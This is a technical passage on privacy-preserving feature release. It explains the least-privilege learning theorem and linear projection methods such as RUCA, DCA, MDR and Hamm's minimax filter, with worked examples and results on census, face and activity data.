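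A classifier that predicts a balanced label with 90% accuracy has a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. For some attribute, an attacker who sees the release must therefore be at least 1.8 times as likely to guess correctly as one who knows only y.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof looks for the attribute that the release exposes most. If N records are equally likely, this attribute is the identity of the record. A blind guess is right with probability 1/N. An attacker who sees z names the record most likely to produce it, which multiplies the chance of success by

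Σ_z max over x of P(z given x).

The logarithm of this sum is the *maximal leakage*. If some records are more common, the worst attribute splits them into randomly numbered copies so that all copies are equally likely.

The release depends on y only through the record, so the gain about y cannot exceed the maximal leakage. This leakage is the same for an attacker who already knows y. Knowing y restricts the maximum in the formula to records that could have that label, but by assumption every record could have any label, so the sum does not change. The maximal leakage given y is therefore at least as large as the utility.

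For example, the attribute could be whether a photo is of kind A or kind B, which are equally common. Annotators label kind A as smiling 90% of the time and kind B 10%. The release includes the kind, so the recipient can predict the label with 90% accuracy, a gain of 0.85. An attacker who knows the label can already guess the kind with 90% accuracy, and the release raises this to 100%, a gain of only 0.15.

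A more exposed attribute can be made by assigning each photo a number from 1 to 10. Among photos labelled as smiling, every A photo gets a random number from 1 to 9, and every B photo gets 10. Among photos labelled as not smiling, A and B are swapped. All ten numbers are equally common, so an attacker who knows only the label guesses the number correctly 10% of the time. With the release, the attacker is right 20% of the time. This gain of 1 exceeds the utility of 0.85, although the number is meaningless and the attacker is usually wrong.

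### If the label is a fixed function of the record

The theorem no longer applies if each record can have only one label. Knowing y then rules out all records with a different label, and the owner can simply compute y and release nothing else. The attacker then learns only what y reveals.

In theory, the slightest label noise removes this solution. If annotators departed from the usual label once in a million photos, the theorem would apply again. But the worst leak in the photo example would then raise the attacker's chance of guessing an attribute from one in a million to two in a million. Because the condition measures ratios, it counts this as equal to a rise from 50% to 100%. The theorem is therefore no reason for an owner to avoid sending a predicted label instead of a feature vector when they can.

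Sending a model's scores is riskier than sending its answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models to say in one word whether an image contained a certain object. They then trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the model's logits, the scores it assigns to possible next words. The two scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affect the answer, such as added image noise. Larger sets of scores revealed more: when the question was about a blue sphere, for instance, they revealed its size and material and, to some extent, the properties of other objects in the image.

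### Local differential privacy and the same ceiling

Local differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised transform can depend on the record. Stadler and colleagues write the guarantee in base 2 instead of the usual e, so that P(z given x) ≤ 2^ε · P(z given x′) for any two records x and x′. They prove that a transform with this guarantee satisfies the least-privilege condition with γ = ε. Each term in the sum for the maximal leakage is at most 2^ε times the probability of z for one fixed record. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is at most 2^ε.

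Stadler and colleagues conclude that least-privilege learning cannot offer the advantage in utility over differential privacy that its supporters had hoped for. The proof shows only that both have the same upper limit on utility, and local differential privacy may not come close to that limit. With ε = 1, it allows at most 67% accuracy in predicting a balanced binary label, while the limit for γ = 1 is 100%. The release in the photo example would nearly reach that limit if annotators rarely disagreed. The least-privilege condition is also the weaker guarantee, because it averages over the population, while local differential privacy protects every record.

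### Testing the theorem on faces

The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, and that attribute could be as artificial as the random numbers above. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested ordinary attributes, using 13,143 face images from the LFWA+ collection. They chose 12 labels, such as "smiling", "oval face" and "heavy makeup", trained a network to predict one of them, and released the network's last layer of features. The attacker was a random forest of 50 decision trees, trained on a separate 20% of the images. It predicted one of the other attributes from the released features and the true task label. They averaged the results of each experiment over five runs.

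For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the recipient's gain on the task. Features trained to detect smiling helped predict whether a person was white, and features for an oval face revealed gender. Stadler and colleagues then retrained each network to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but in every case the attacker's gain on some other attribute still exceeded the recipient's gain on the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

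Other data showed a similar pattern. With a different hiding method on census records, the gain for two of four attributes exceeded the utility. In Texas hospital records, every task had at least one attribute whose gain exceeded the utility.

These results matter more to a data owner than the theorem does, because people care about the exposed attributes. The comparison with utility is less informative, because if 90% of faces share a task label, even perfect prediction has a gain of only 0.15, and a modest leak of a balanced attribute can exceed that.

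### Hiding one named attribute may still work

Neither the theorem nor the face experiment shows that a particular attribute must leak. Stadler and colleagues note that it is sometimes possible to restrict leakage of a single attribute. For example, if y and s are unrelated, releasing y alone hides s completely.

An owner may want to keep more than y. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much of the whole record a release can keep when no task has been chosen. It assumes that there are finitely many possible records and that each occurs in only one group. A release independent of s can then keep at most H(x given s) bits of the record. For a balanced binary attribute, this is one bit less than the full record, a small loss if the record contains hundreds of bits.

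If the owner can pair every record in one group with an equally likely record in the other, releasing only the pair's number reaches this maximum. The release may still not be useful for a particular task, because the two records in a pair may have different task labels. With a = 0.4, at least 40% of the pairs must have different labels, which gives the simple bound again.

An owner with several attributes to hide can treat each combination of their values as a separate group. Sex and three age bands, for example, make six groups. The simple bound then applies to any two groups, and the pair with the largest difference in the share of people with y = 1 gives the strongest bound. Hiding more attributes can increase this largest difference but never reduce it.

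## Computing a projection from class means and choosing the trade-off

Ratio Utility and Cost Analysis (RUCA) computes a linear projection from a sample of records with known labels. Al and colleagues designed it to find directions along which the task classes have different averages and the attribute classes have similar ones. The owner sets the balance with one number, the privacy weight ρp. A higher weight hides more of the sensitive attribute s and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on the task label y.

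### The procedure

The owner starts with N records of M features each, and with y and s for every record.

1. Compute the overall mean μ and the total scatter matrix S̄ = Σ_i (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ.
2. Average the records in each task class, and compute the between-class scatter matrix for the task, S_BU (U stands for utility).
3. Average the records in each attribute class, and compute the between-class scatter matrix for the attribute, S_BP (P stands for privacy).
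4. Choose ρp and form the sum S̄ + ρp S_BP + ρI. Here I is the identity matrix and ρ is a small positive number. It keeps the calculation stable if, for example, two features always move together.
5. Find the vectors w and numbers λ that satisfy S_BU w = λ (S̄ + ρp S_BP + ρI) w. This is a *generalised eigenvalue problem*, which standard software can solve. An ordinary eigenvalue problem has the identity matrix in place of the sum in brackets.
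6. Keep the K vectors with the largest λ as the columns of W, and release z = Wᵀx.

The number λ is a score for the direction w. Let t be the fraction of the total scatter along w that lies between the task classes (the task share), and let q be the fraction that lies between the attribute classes (the attribute share). If ρ is small enough to ignore, then

λ = t / (1 + ρp q).

When ρp = 4, for example, a direction with an attribute share of 0.25 scores half as much as a direction with the same task share and an attribute share of 0.

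For the four phone records in the earlier example, the matrices are S̄ = [20 16; 16 20], S_BU = [16 8; 8 4] and S_BP = [4 8; 8 16]. The direction (2, −1) has t = 1 and q = 0, so no other direction can do better at any ρp. RUCA therefore gives the weights used in the example, even with ρp = 0, when the calculation does not use s.

### DCA and MDR

With ρp = 0, RUCA becomes Kung's discriminant component analysis (DCA), which maximises the task share. This is equivalent to maximising the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter, because the two add up to the total scatter. For example, a task share of 0.8 means a ratio of 4. DCA protects s only through the information it discards, which was enough in the phone example because the two labels were unrelated.

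The *multiclass discriminant ratio* (MDR), which Diamantaras and Kung proposed in 2016, puts more emphasis on privacy. It leaves out the total scatter and solves

S_BU w = λ (S_BP + ρI) w.

RUCA only roughly becomes MDR when ρp is very large. Al and colleagues write that it does so because ρp S_BP then dominates the sum, but S_BP is zero along most directions, whatever the value of ρp. With P attribute classes, S_BP covers at most P − 1 dimensions. In the activity data, with 21 people and 561 features, everyone therefore has the same average in at least 541 dimensions. A very large ρp confines RUCA to these dimensions, where it still compares the task scatter with the total scatter. MDR compares the task scatter only with ρI there, so it favours the direction with the largest gap between the task classes, however noisy that direction is.

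Suppose that two uncorrelated features have averages that do not depend on s. The first has class averages for y of +3 and −3 and a total variance of 100. The second has class averages of +1 and −1 and a total variance of 1.25. MDR uses the weights (3, 1), which give a task share of only 0.11. RUCA divides each gap between class averages by the feature's variance, which gives the weights (0.03, 0.8) and a task share of 0.89. If the owner now expresses the first feature in a unit ten times as large, its averages become ±0.3 and its variance becomes 1. MDR's task share rises to 0.89, although the data are the same. For RUCA, the unit makes no difference as long as ρ is negligible.

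### How many columns to keep

Like DCA, RUCA has at most L − 1 useful directions for L task classes. This is because the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero. Any L − 1 of them determine the last, so together they span at most L − 1 dimensions.

Further columns all have λ = 0, so they cannot be ranked by eigenvalue. Al and colleagues suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to S_BU if an owner wants a ranking, but they expect these columns to contribute little to the task. The columns can still help an attacker, and if the owner keeps M independent columns, the attacker can invert W and recover the original record, whatever the value of ρp.

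The limit of L − 1 applies only to differences between class averages. Two classes with the same average can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear classifier can use that difference. How much this matters depends on the data. Accuracy in recognising activities was 92.1% with five DCA columns and 93.0% with all 561 features. In recognising 21 people, it was 58.5% with 20 columns and 64.9% with all the features.

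An owner can also keep fewer than L − 1 columns. Al and colleagues added columns one at a time and plotted a *trade-off curve* of task accuracy against one minus the attacker's accuracy. They stopped when additional columns mainly helped the attacker.

### An example with two features

In the phone example, the owner could hide s without losing information about y. In the next example, hiding s does lose some. The data are already whitened, so the total variance is 1 in every direction, and both labels are balanced. Records with y = 1 have the average u = (0.8, 0.4), and records with y = 0 have the average −u. Records with s = 1 have the average v = (0.7, 0), and records with s = 0 have the average −v. These averages are possible only if the association a between y and s is between 0.24 and 0.88.

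After division by N, the total scatter matrix is the identity, S_BU is uuᵀ and S_BP is vvᵀ = [0.49 0; 0 0]. The sum in step 4, without ρ, is then [1 + 0.49ρp 0; 0 1]. With two task classes there is only one useful direction, which is the inverse of this matrix times u:

w ∝ (0.8/(1 + 0.49ρp), 0.4).

For ρp = 4, w is (0.27, 0.4). The task share is (wᵀu)²/(wᵀw) = 0.1415/0.2330 = 0.61, and the attribute share is (wᵀv)²/(wᵀw) = 0.0358/0.2330 = 0.15.

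| ρp | Direction w | Task share | Attribute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DCA) | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.40) | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 4 | (0.27, 0.40) | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 16 | (0.09, 0.40) | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Infinity | (0, 0.40) | 0.16 | 0 |

As ρp rises, each further reduction in attribute share takes away more task share. Raising ρp from 0 to 1 lowers the task share by about 0.3 for each unit of attribute share removed. The rate is 2.2 between 4 and 16, and almost 7 for the last 0.02 of attribute share. This pattern is general because DCA maximises the task share, so a small turn away from its direction hardly lowers the task share. The attribute share is usually not at a minimum there, so it falls immediately. If DCA leaves an attribute exposed, a small ρp is therefore nearly always worth trying.

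### Several attributes

An owner with several attributes to hide gives each one its own scatter matrix and its own weight, so that the sum in step 4 becomes

S̄ + ρp₁ S_BP₁ + ρp₂ S_BP₂ + … + ρI.

An attribute that DCA already hides can have a weight of 0. However, penalising two attributes separately does not hide their combination. Married women and unmarried men could have one average and everyone else another, even if women have the same average as men, and married people the same average as unmarried people. To cover such cases, the owner can again make each combination a separate class.

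### The census experiment

Al and colleagues tested RUCA on the Adult data set, a public collection of US census records. The task label was whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attributes were gender and marital status (married, never married or formerly married). After removing incomplete records and balancing the classes, they had 10,086 training records and 4,962 test records, each with 29 features.

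They repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with a random tenth of the training records. The recipient and the attacker both trained on projected records, using a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, a standard classifier that can draw curved boundaries. With two income classes, K was 1, so each person's release was a single number.

| Release | Income | Marital status (attacker) | Gender (attacker) |
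|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 86.91% | 81.78% | 75.63% |
| DCA (ρp = 0) | 86.24% | 58.41% | 52.49% |
| RUCA, ρp = 1 | 85.67% | 50.66% | 52.07% |
| RUCA, ρp = 2 | 84.97% | 45.80% | 51.61% |
| RUCA, ρp = 4 | 84.07% | 40.40% | 51.31% |
| RUCA, ρp = 8 | 83.30% | 37.05% | 51.17% |
| RUCA, ρp = 16 | 82.99% | 35.87% | 51.21% |
| MDR | 81.93% | 36.64% | 54.40% |
| PCA | 81.06% | 38.20% | 55.59% |
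| Random projection | 81.07% | 40.22% | 53.63% |

DCA alone brought the attacker's accuracy for gender close to the chance level of 50%, so Al and colleagues applied the privacy weight only to marital status, where the chance level is 33.3%. With ρp = 16, the attacker's accuracy was only 2.5 points above chance. MDR, PCA and random projection are poor choices here because, for each one, some RUCA setting gives higher income accuracy and lower attacker accuracy on both attributes.

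### Putting a price on privacy

None of the RUCA settings in the table beats another on both income and marital status, so the owner has to decide how much privacy is worth. Al and colleagues use the measure

performance = task accuracy + β (1 − attacker accuracy),

where β is the privacy price. At β = 0.1, the owner would give up one point of task accuracy to lower the attacker's accuracy by ten points.

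The table gives the value of β above which each setting becomes better than the one before it. Going from DCA to ρp = 1 lowers income accuracy by 0.57 points and the attacker's accuracy for marital status by 7.75 points. The two settings therefore perform equally well at β = 0.57/7.75, or about 0.073, and ρp = 1 is better when β is larger.

| Change | Task accuracy lost | Attacker accuracy removed | Worthwhile if β exceeds |
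|---|---|---|---|
| Original record to DCA | 0.67 | 23.37 | 0.029 |
| DCA to ρp = 1 | 0.57 | 7.75 | 0.073 |
| ρp = 1 to 2 | 0.70 | 4.86 | 0.144 |
| ρp = 2 to 4 | 0.90 | 5.40 | 0.167 |
| ρp = 4 to 8 | 0.77 | 3.35 | 0.230 |
| ρp = 8 to 16 | 0.31 | 1.18 | 0.263 |

An owner willing to trade utility for privacy at a rate of 0.2 would therefore choose ρp = 4. As in the two-feature example, each step gives up more utility than the last. The gap between the first two rows and the rest shows that an owner who cares even slightly about privacy should not release the original record.

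No formula converts β into the privacy weight ρp, because β applies to the accuracy of classifiers and ρp applies to scatter. The owner therefore has to try several weights and measure the results. The measurements should come from records that are not used in the final evaluation, or the chosen setting will look better than it is. Al and colleagues left automatic selection of the weights to future work.

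The measure also has the weaknesses of accuracy. A fall from 58% to 57% counts as much as a fall from 35% to 34%, although the second removes a much larger share of what the attacker can still learn. The formula covers only one attribute, so an owner who also wants to hide gender would need to add a term with its own weight.

### How much of the income accuracy is guessing

Random projection, which ignores both labels, still allowed 81% accuracy in predicting income. Guessing "low income" for everyone might be about as accurate. Al and colleagues do not report the accuracy of that guess, but it can be estimated from the public data.

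According to the *uci census codebook*, 75.2% of people with complete records in the data set earn $50,000 or less. The experiment used a different mix of people. Its training and test sets have 6 · 1,681 and 6 · 827 records, which suggests that each set has equal numbers from the six combinations of gender and marital status. Married people, who more often have high incomes, would then make up a third of the sample, compared with almost half of the original data.

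*PLUTO* (2014), a paper on regression trees that analyses the same data, reports that 47% of married women and 45% of married men have a high income, and that 62% of the men and 15% of the women are married. Overall, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women have a high income, according to the label counts of Zhao and colleagues. These figures imply that about 9% of unmarried men and 5% of unmarried women have a high income. In the balanced sample, the share with a high income is then roughly (46 + 7 + 7)/3 = 20%. Answering "low income" for everyone would therefore be right 80% of the time, give or take a percentage point or two.

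Random projection and PCA were therefore barely better than guessing. By the same estimate, the original records improve on guessing by only about 7 points, so RUCA's loss of 3 or 4 points is substantial.

| Release | Income: points above guessing (estimated) | Marital status: attacker's points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 6.9 | 48.4 |
| DCA | 6.2 | 25.1 |
| RUCA, ρp = 4 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
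| RUCA, ρp = 16 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Random projection | 1.1 | 6.9 |

The trade-off is still favourable. With ρp = 4, the recipient keeps about 60% of the usable information, as measured by accuracy, and the attacker keeps 15%. But going from ρp = 16 to no release would lose about 3 points of income accuracy and remove the attacker's last 2.5 points, so releasing nothing is better if removing one point of the attacker's accuracy is worth more than around 1.2 points of income accuracy. This threshold is lower than the table of accuracies suggests.

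Zhuang and Chang (2020), in *Utility-aware Privacy-preserving Data Releasing*, avoided the problem by balancing income as well. They used 3,000 records from the same data set, with 750 for each combination of income and gender, so that guessing was right 50% of the time. Accuracy on income was 58.3% with random projection, 80.0% with DCA and 84.5% with the original records.

### The activity experiments

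The activity data of Al and colleagues come from the public Human Activity Recognition (HAR) data set. They ran the experiment once with activity as the task label and identity as the sensitive attribute, and once with the roles reversed. In the first case, they tested activity recognition on people who were not in the training data and tested identification on new records from the 21 people who were. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each using a quarter of the roughly 4,000 training records.

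| Release | Activity (task, K = 5) | Identity (attacker) | Identity (task, K = 20) | Activity (attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 93.01% | 62.64% | 64.85% | 95.77% |
| DCA | 92.07% | 23.95% | 58.52% | 79.41% |
| RUCA, ρp = 1 | 92.37% | 22.98% | 58.91% | 74.70% |
| RUCA, ρp = 10 | 92.24% | 21.98% | 59.06% | 70.21% |
| RUCA, ρp = 100 | 91.34% | 21.20% | 59.05% | 69.84% |
| RUCA, ρp = 1000 | 90.99% | 20.93% | 59.03% | 69.81% |
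| MDR | 89.68% | 22.53% | 52.57% | 73.46% |
| PCA | 79.61% | 30.20% | 50.07% | 90.37% |
| Random projection | 56.14% | 14.73% | 38.47% | 81.72% |

Most of the protection of identity came from reducing 561 numbers to five. DCA alone cut the attacker's accuracy from 62.6% to 24.0%. The largest privacy weight lowered it only another 3 points, to 20.9%, which is still more than four times the chance level of 4.8%. Al and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the slight lead of ρp = 1 over DCA on activity, may be noise.

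The table also supports the distinction between MDR and a large ρp. RUCA with ρp = 1000 was better than MDR on both labels in both experiments, and it led by 6.5 points when identity was the task. On Portuguese bank data, Zhuang and Chang found that with DCA, a recipient could predict whether a client would take up an offer with 84.8% accuracy, and an attacker could predict marital status with 38.0% accuracy. MDR lowered the task accuracy by 13 points but the attacker's accuracy by only 1.2.

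Hiding activity while releasing identity worked much less well. The attacker still recognised the activity in 70% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. One likely reason is that the signals from walking and lying down differ in far more than their averages, and 20 numbers can still carry many of those differences. The owner would do better to release the original records if the weight on privacy is below about 0.22, and to release nothing if it is above about 1.0.

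Random projection gave the lowest attacker accuracy for identity, 6.20 points below RUCA at ρp = 1000, but its task accuracy was 34.85 points lower. It is therefore better than RUCA only if β exceeds 34.85/6.20, or 5.62. At those values of β, releasing nothing is better than either method. The recipient then guesses the activity correctly about one time in six, and the attacker identifies the person 4.8% of the time. Releasing nothing beats RUCA when β is above roughly 4.6 and random projection when β is above roughly 4.0, so random projection is never the best of the three options.

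### What class means cannot detect

RUCA compares only the averages of the attribute classes. In the earlier example, the release is 0 or 10 for people with s = 1 and 5 for everyone else, so both groups average 5. The attribute share is therefore zero, and no value of ρp would penalise this direction, although the release reveals s completely.

Al, Yagli and Kung (2020) show in *Privacy Enhancing Machine Learning via Removal of Unwanted Dependencies* that the lowest squared error of a regularised linear regression predicting s from z is a constant minus the trace of (S̄ + ρI)⁻¹S_B, where both scatter matrices refer to the release. Separating the class means is therefore equivalent to predicting the label linearly. A penalty based on class means hinders linear prediction of s but may not affect nonlinear prediction.

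They tested the consequences with *discriminant utility-cost analysis* (DUCA), a close relative of RUCA. DUCA subtracts the attribute scatter from the task scatter, whereas RUCA adds it to the denominator. For one direction, DUCA maximises t − λ_P q, where λ_P is its privacy weight. They used the HAR records of all 30 people, with K = 50, and records from another sensor data set, MHEALTH, with 23 features, 10 people and K = 10. They trained four attackers on the projected data: a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, a random forest of 250 trees and a neural network. The reported leakage is the accuracy of the most accurate attacker.

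DUCA did relatively poorly. Once it had removed the linear correlations with identity, raising the privacy weight further had no effect. RUCA behaved similarly in the HAR table, where raising ρp from 100 to 1000 changed the attacker's accuracy by only 0.27 points. DUCA's result may make RUCA look somewhat worse than it is, because releasing 50 numbers gives the attacker more information than releasing five.

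Al, Yagli and Kung then kept the linear projection but replaced the penalty with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares entire distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two releases are:

MMD² = average k within s = 1 + average k within s = 0 − 2 · average k between the groups.

For the releases 0, 10 and 5, take k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²/50). The average similarity is 0.57 among people with s = 1, 1 among the others, and 0.61 between the groups, so MMD² = 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 ≈ 0.35, computed from unrounded values. The difference in means was 0, but the positive MMD shows that the distributions differ.

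On the HAR data, the MMD penalty gave a significantly better trade-off than DUCA, although both released linear projections of the same size. RUCA's weakness on these data is therefore due partly to its criterion, not only to its linearity. An extended version, which trained the projection together with the recipient's neural network and set negative outputs to zero, brought identification close to chance with little loss of task accuracy. On MHEALTH, the MMD penalty alone helped very little. Having only 23 features and 10 outputs left less freedom to find a direction that served the task and hid the person.

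The MMD is the better criterion, but minimising it takes many small steps of gradient descent, each comparing all pairs of records in a batch, whereas RUCA requires one matrix calculation. Unlike RUCA, it also gives the owner no simple account of what each direction contributes.

### The kernel version

Kernels can also make the projection nonlinear. Chanyaswad, Chang and Kung (2021), in *A Compressive Multi-Kernel Method for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, applied DCA to nonlinear features that a kernel defines without the owner having to compute them. They used several kernels, compressing the data to five dimensions with each one for the six activities. They then added the results, giving larger weights to kernels that separated the activities better. The method does not use identity labels and has no counterpart to ρp, so any protection comes from compression alone.

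| Method | Activity, HAR | Identity, HAR | Activity, MHEALTH | Identity, MHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 16.67% | 5.00% | 16.67% | 10.00% |
| One Gaussian kernel | 86.20% | 6.48% | 78.33% | 15.11% |
| One Laplacian kernel | 90.83% | 5.00% | 78.11% | 10.56% |
| Several kernels, equal weights | 90.65% | 6.57% | 87.11% | 14.22% |
| Several kernels, weighted by separation | 91.39% | 5.00% | 86.56% | 15.44% |

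The experiments are not comparable with those for RUCA, which left identification at 21% on HAR, so the figures here may look far better than they should. Chanyaswad and colleagues used 20 people instead of 21 and their own split, with 5,451 training and 1,080 test records. They also obtained only 51.0% for activity with a linear kernel, although DCA with a linear kernel is in principle the same as ordinary DCA, which reached 92.1% in the experiment of Al and colleagues and 94.6% in that of Zhuang and Chang. The gap of more than 40 points must come from some other difference, such as the classifier's settings or the amount of regularisation.

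The attacker was probably weak as well. An SVM that receives the compressed kernel directly can separate the compressed records only with straight boundaries, while the attackers on RUCA could use curved ones. In six of the sixteen results for HAR, identification accuracy was exactly 5.00%, which is the score of a classifier that predicts the same person every time, if all 20 people have equally many test records. This attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence that the compressed data hide identity.

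### Use and testing since 2017

RUCA seems to have had little testing outside the original paper, and there is no sign that anyone has used it in a product or service. Later work has mostly extended the approach. *Distributed Differential Utility/Cost Analysis for Privacy Protection* (2019) adapts DUCA to networks in which no single party can collect all the data. Each node exchanges projection matrices with its direct neighbours and combines them.

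Zhuang and Chang came closest to a test. Their method, Joint Utility/Privacy Analysis (JUPA), solves

(S_BU + ρ₁′ S_WP) w = λ (S_WU + ρ₁ S_BP + ρ₀I) w,

where S_WU and S_WP are the within-class scatter matrices for the task and the attribute. The new term ρ₁′ S_WP rewards directions along which people with the same attribute value differ widely, so that the attribute classes overlap more. RUCA is the special case ρ₁′ = 0, but Zhuang and Chang ran only settings with ρ₁′ of 1 or more.

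The JUPA experiments used 3,600 HAR records from 30 people, with the same number for each combination of person and activity. DCA classified activity with 94.6% accuracy and allowed 23.6% accuracy in identifying the person, close to its results in the RUCA paper. With ρ₁ = 10,000 and ρ₁′ = 1, JUPA reached 92.5% for activity and 13.6% for identification. Random projection had about the same identification accuracy, 13.8%, but only 60.3% for activity. JUPA's identification accuracy is still about four times the chance level of 3.3%.

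Zhuang and Chang therefore added a step that moves each projected record towards a randomly chosen person until a test assigns it to that person. This reduced identification to between 3.3% and 4.6% for all projections. Their proof of privacy covers only attackers who train on public data, not those who train on records that have already gone through this step.

These tests are not fully independent of the original work. The papers on RUCA, the kernel method, JUPA and the comparison with MMD have overlapping author lists and acknowledge the same contract from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

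## Training a filter against a simulated attacker

RUCA reduces an attacker's accuracy only indirectly, through class averages. In the earlier example with releases of 0, 5 and 10, an attacker needed two thresholds to exploit differences that the averages don't show, but one can be enough. Suppose the release is 0 for everyone with s = 0. For people with s = 1, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both groups average 0, but if they are equally large, an attacker who guesses s = 1 whenever the release is above 0.5 is right 95% of the time.

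Class averages can also mislead when the attribute has many classes. If one person's readings are far from everyone else's, that person may account for most of the between-class scatter. RUCA then mainly hides that person, and an attacker may still be able to tell the others apart.

The owner can instead train an attacker and adjust the transform until this attacker predicts the sensitive attribute poorly. *Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2017) gives a general method for this that works for projections and neural networks.

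### The minimax objective

A filter turns a record x into a release z = g(x; u), where u stands for its adjustable numbers. For a projection, these are the entries of W. A simulated attacker with parameters v predicts s from z with an average loss of f_priv(u, v), and a simulated recipient with parameters w predicts y with an average loss of f_task(u, w). Lower losses mean better predictions. The owner has to expect the best attacker for whichever filter they choose, so they look for the filter that solves

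min over u of [ max over v of −f_priv(u, v) + η · min over w of f_task(u, w) ].

Raising the task weight η (ρ in the paper) favours the task, which is the opposite of the effect of raising RUCA's privacy weight. Suppose one filter leaves the attacker with a loss of 0.60 and the recipient with 0.30, and another leaves them with 0.69 and 0.32. The second filter adds 0.09 to the attacker's loss and 0.02 to the recipient's, so it is better if η is below 0.09/0.02 = 4.5.

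An owner who wants to hide several attributes can add one attacker for each, each with its own weight. If no task has been agreed on, f_task can measure how well the recipient reconstructs the original record.

### The alternating algorithm

Hamm's algorithm switches between training the two classifiers and improving the filter.

1. Choose a starting filter. For a projection, Hamm uses an eigenvalue problem that is almost the same as MDR's.
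2. Pass the training records through the filter. Train the attacker and the recipient on the releases until each is close to its lowest loss.
3. Hold both classifiers fixed and compute the gradients of their losses with respect to u. The gradient of f_priv minus η times the gradient of f_task is the direction in which to change the filter.
4. Search along this direction for a good step length, and update u.
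5. Go back to step 2, and stop when progress becomes slow. This took between 20 and 200 rounds in Hamm's experiments.

Step 3 holds the attacker fixed, although the best attacker changes with the filter. A theorem by Danskin (1967) justifies this if there is only one best attacker. That attacker's loss is at a minimum, so a slight change in its parameters has almost no effect on the loss. Regularised logistic regression has only one best attacker, but neural networks generally don't, so for them the method is a heuristic. Even with a linear filter and linear classifiers, the objective can have several local optima, so the result may depend on the starting filter.

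### The least-squares case

If both classifiers are linear regressions that minimise squared error, the owner can find the best projection without alternating. Let C_xx be the covariance matrix of the centred records, and let C_xs and C_xy be the average products of the records with the labels s and y. For any projection W, the lowest squared error of each classifier is again a constant minus a trace (tr, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The owner therefore minimises the attacker's trace minus η times the recipient's:

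tr[(WᵀC_xxW)⁻¹ Wᵀ(C_xsC_xsᵀ − η C_xyC_xyᵀ)W].

After whitening, this is an ordinary eigenvalue problem. The K eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give the best projection.

If the classes are the same size and the label codes are suitably scaled, C_xsC_xsᵀ and C_xyC_xyᵀ equal RUCA's scatter matrices S_BP and S_BU, each divided by N. The table compares the two methods, leaving out RUCA's small term ρI and reversing the sign of Hamm's matrix so that the largest λ is best in both rows. As before, t is a direction's task share and q is its attribute share.

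| Method | Equation | Score of one direction |
|---|---|---|
| RUCA | S_BU w = λ (S̄ + ρp S_BP) w | t / (1 + ρp q) |
| Minimax filter, least squares | (η S_BU − S_BP) w = λ S̄ w | η t − q |

Hamm's score ranks directions exactly as DUCA does when DUCA's privacy weight is 1/η.

For a single-column release, RUCA and the least-squares filter differ only in how the owner expresses the trade-off. RUCA's largest eigenvalue, λ, is the maximum of t/(1 + ρp q) over all directions, so t − λρp q is at most λ, and RUCA's direction reaches that bound. The same direction therefore maximises ηt − q when η = 1/(λρp). In the earlier example with two whitened features, privacy weights ρp of 1, 4 and 16 correspond to task weights η of 1.70, 0.66 and 0.27.

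The methods can differ when the owner releases several columns. RUCA's score is positive for any direction with some task share, however much that direction reveals about s. Hamm's score is negative when leakage outweighs the benefit, so the owner can stop adding columns once the score reaches zero.

### How little the bound guarantees

A filter trained on a sample may perform worse on new records. For linear filters and linear classifiers, Hamm bounds the difference in the joint objective between the best filter for the sample and the best filter for the whole population:

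difference ≤ 4(1 + η)αr/√N.

Here α is the most the loss can change per unit of a classifier's score (1 for logistic regression), and r is the length of the longest record vector. The filter and the classifiers must have weights with a norm of at most 1.

With η = 10, α = r = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound is 4 · 11/100 = 0.44, which is too loose to guarantee any privacy. Under the same assumptions, an attacker's score lies between −1 and 1, so the best attacker's loss for a binary attribute must lie between 0.31 and 0.69. That range is only 0.38 wide, which is less than the bound. Lowering the bound to 0.04 would require 1.21 million records. The bound also covers only linear attackers and assumes that the owner has found the best filter for the sample, which the alternating algorithm cannot guarantee.

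### Tests on faces, speech and motion

Hamm tested the method on three public data sets, with η = 10 throughout.

| | Faces (GENKI) | Speech (ENTERFACE) | Motion (HAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,740 for training, 100 for testing | 427 | 10,299 from 30 people; 15 people per run |
| Features | 256 | 52 | 561 |
| Columns released (K) | 10 to 100 | 10 to 40 | 10 to 100 |
| Task | Smiling or not | Happy or not | Six activities |
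| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Speaker, out of 43 | Person, out of 15 |
| Task accuracy on raw data | 90% | 84% | 97% |
| Attacker's accuracy on raw data | 90% | 62% | 70% |
| Attacker's chance level | 50% | 2% | 7% |

The comparison included PCA, random projection and two earlier privacy filters. The first filter, *private partial least squares*, comes from the SensorSift system of Enev and colleagues (2012). It finds a unit-length direction along which the release has a high squared covariance with y and a low one with s. This is close to Hamm's least-squares criterion but without the division by total scatter, so, like MDR, it depends on the units of the features. The second, by Whitehill and Movellan (2012), is for images. It computes Fisher's discriminant ratio, which is between-class spread divided by within-class spread, for y and for s, and maximises the logarithm of their quotient.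 Hamm could test it only on faces because it requires binary labels.

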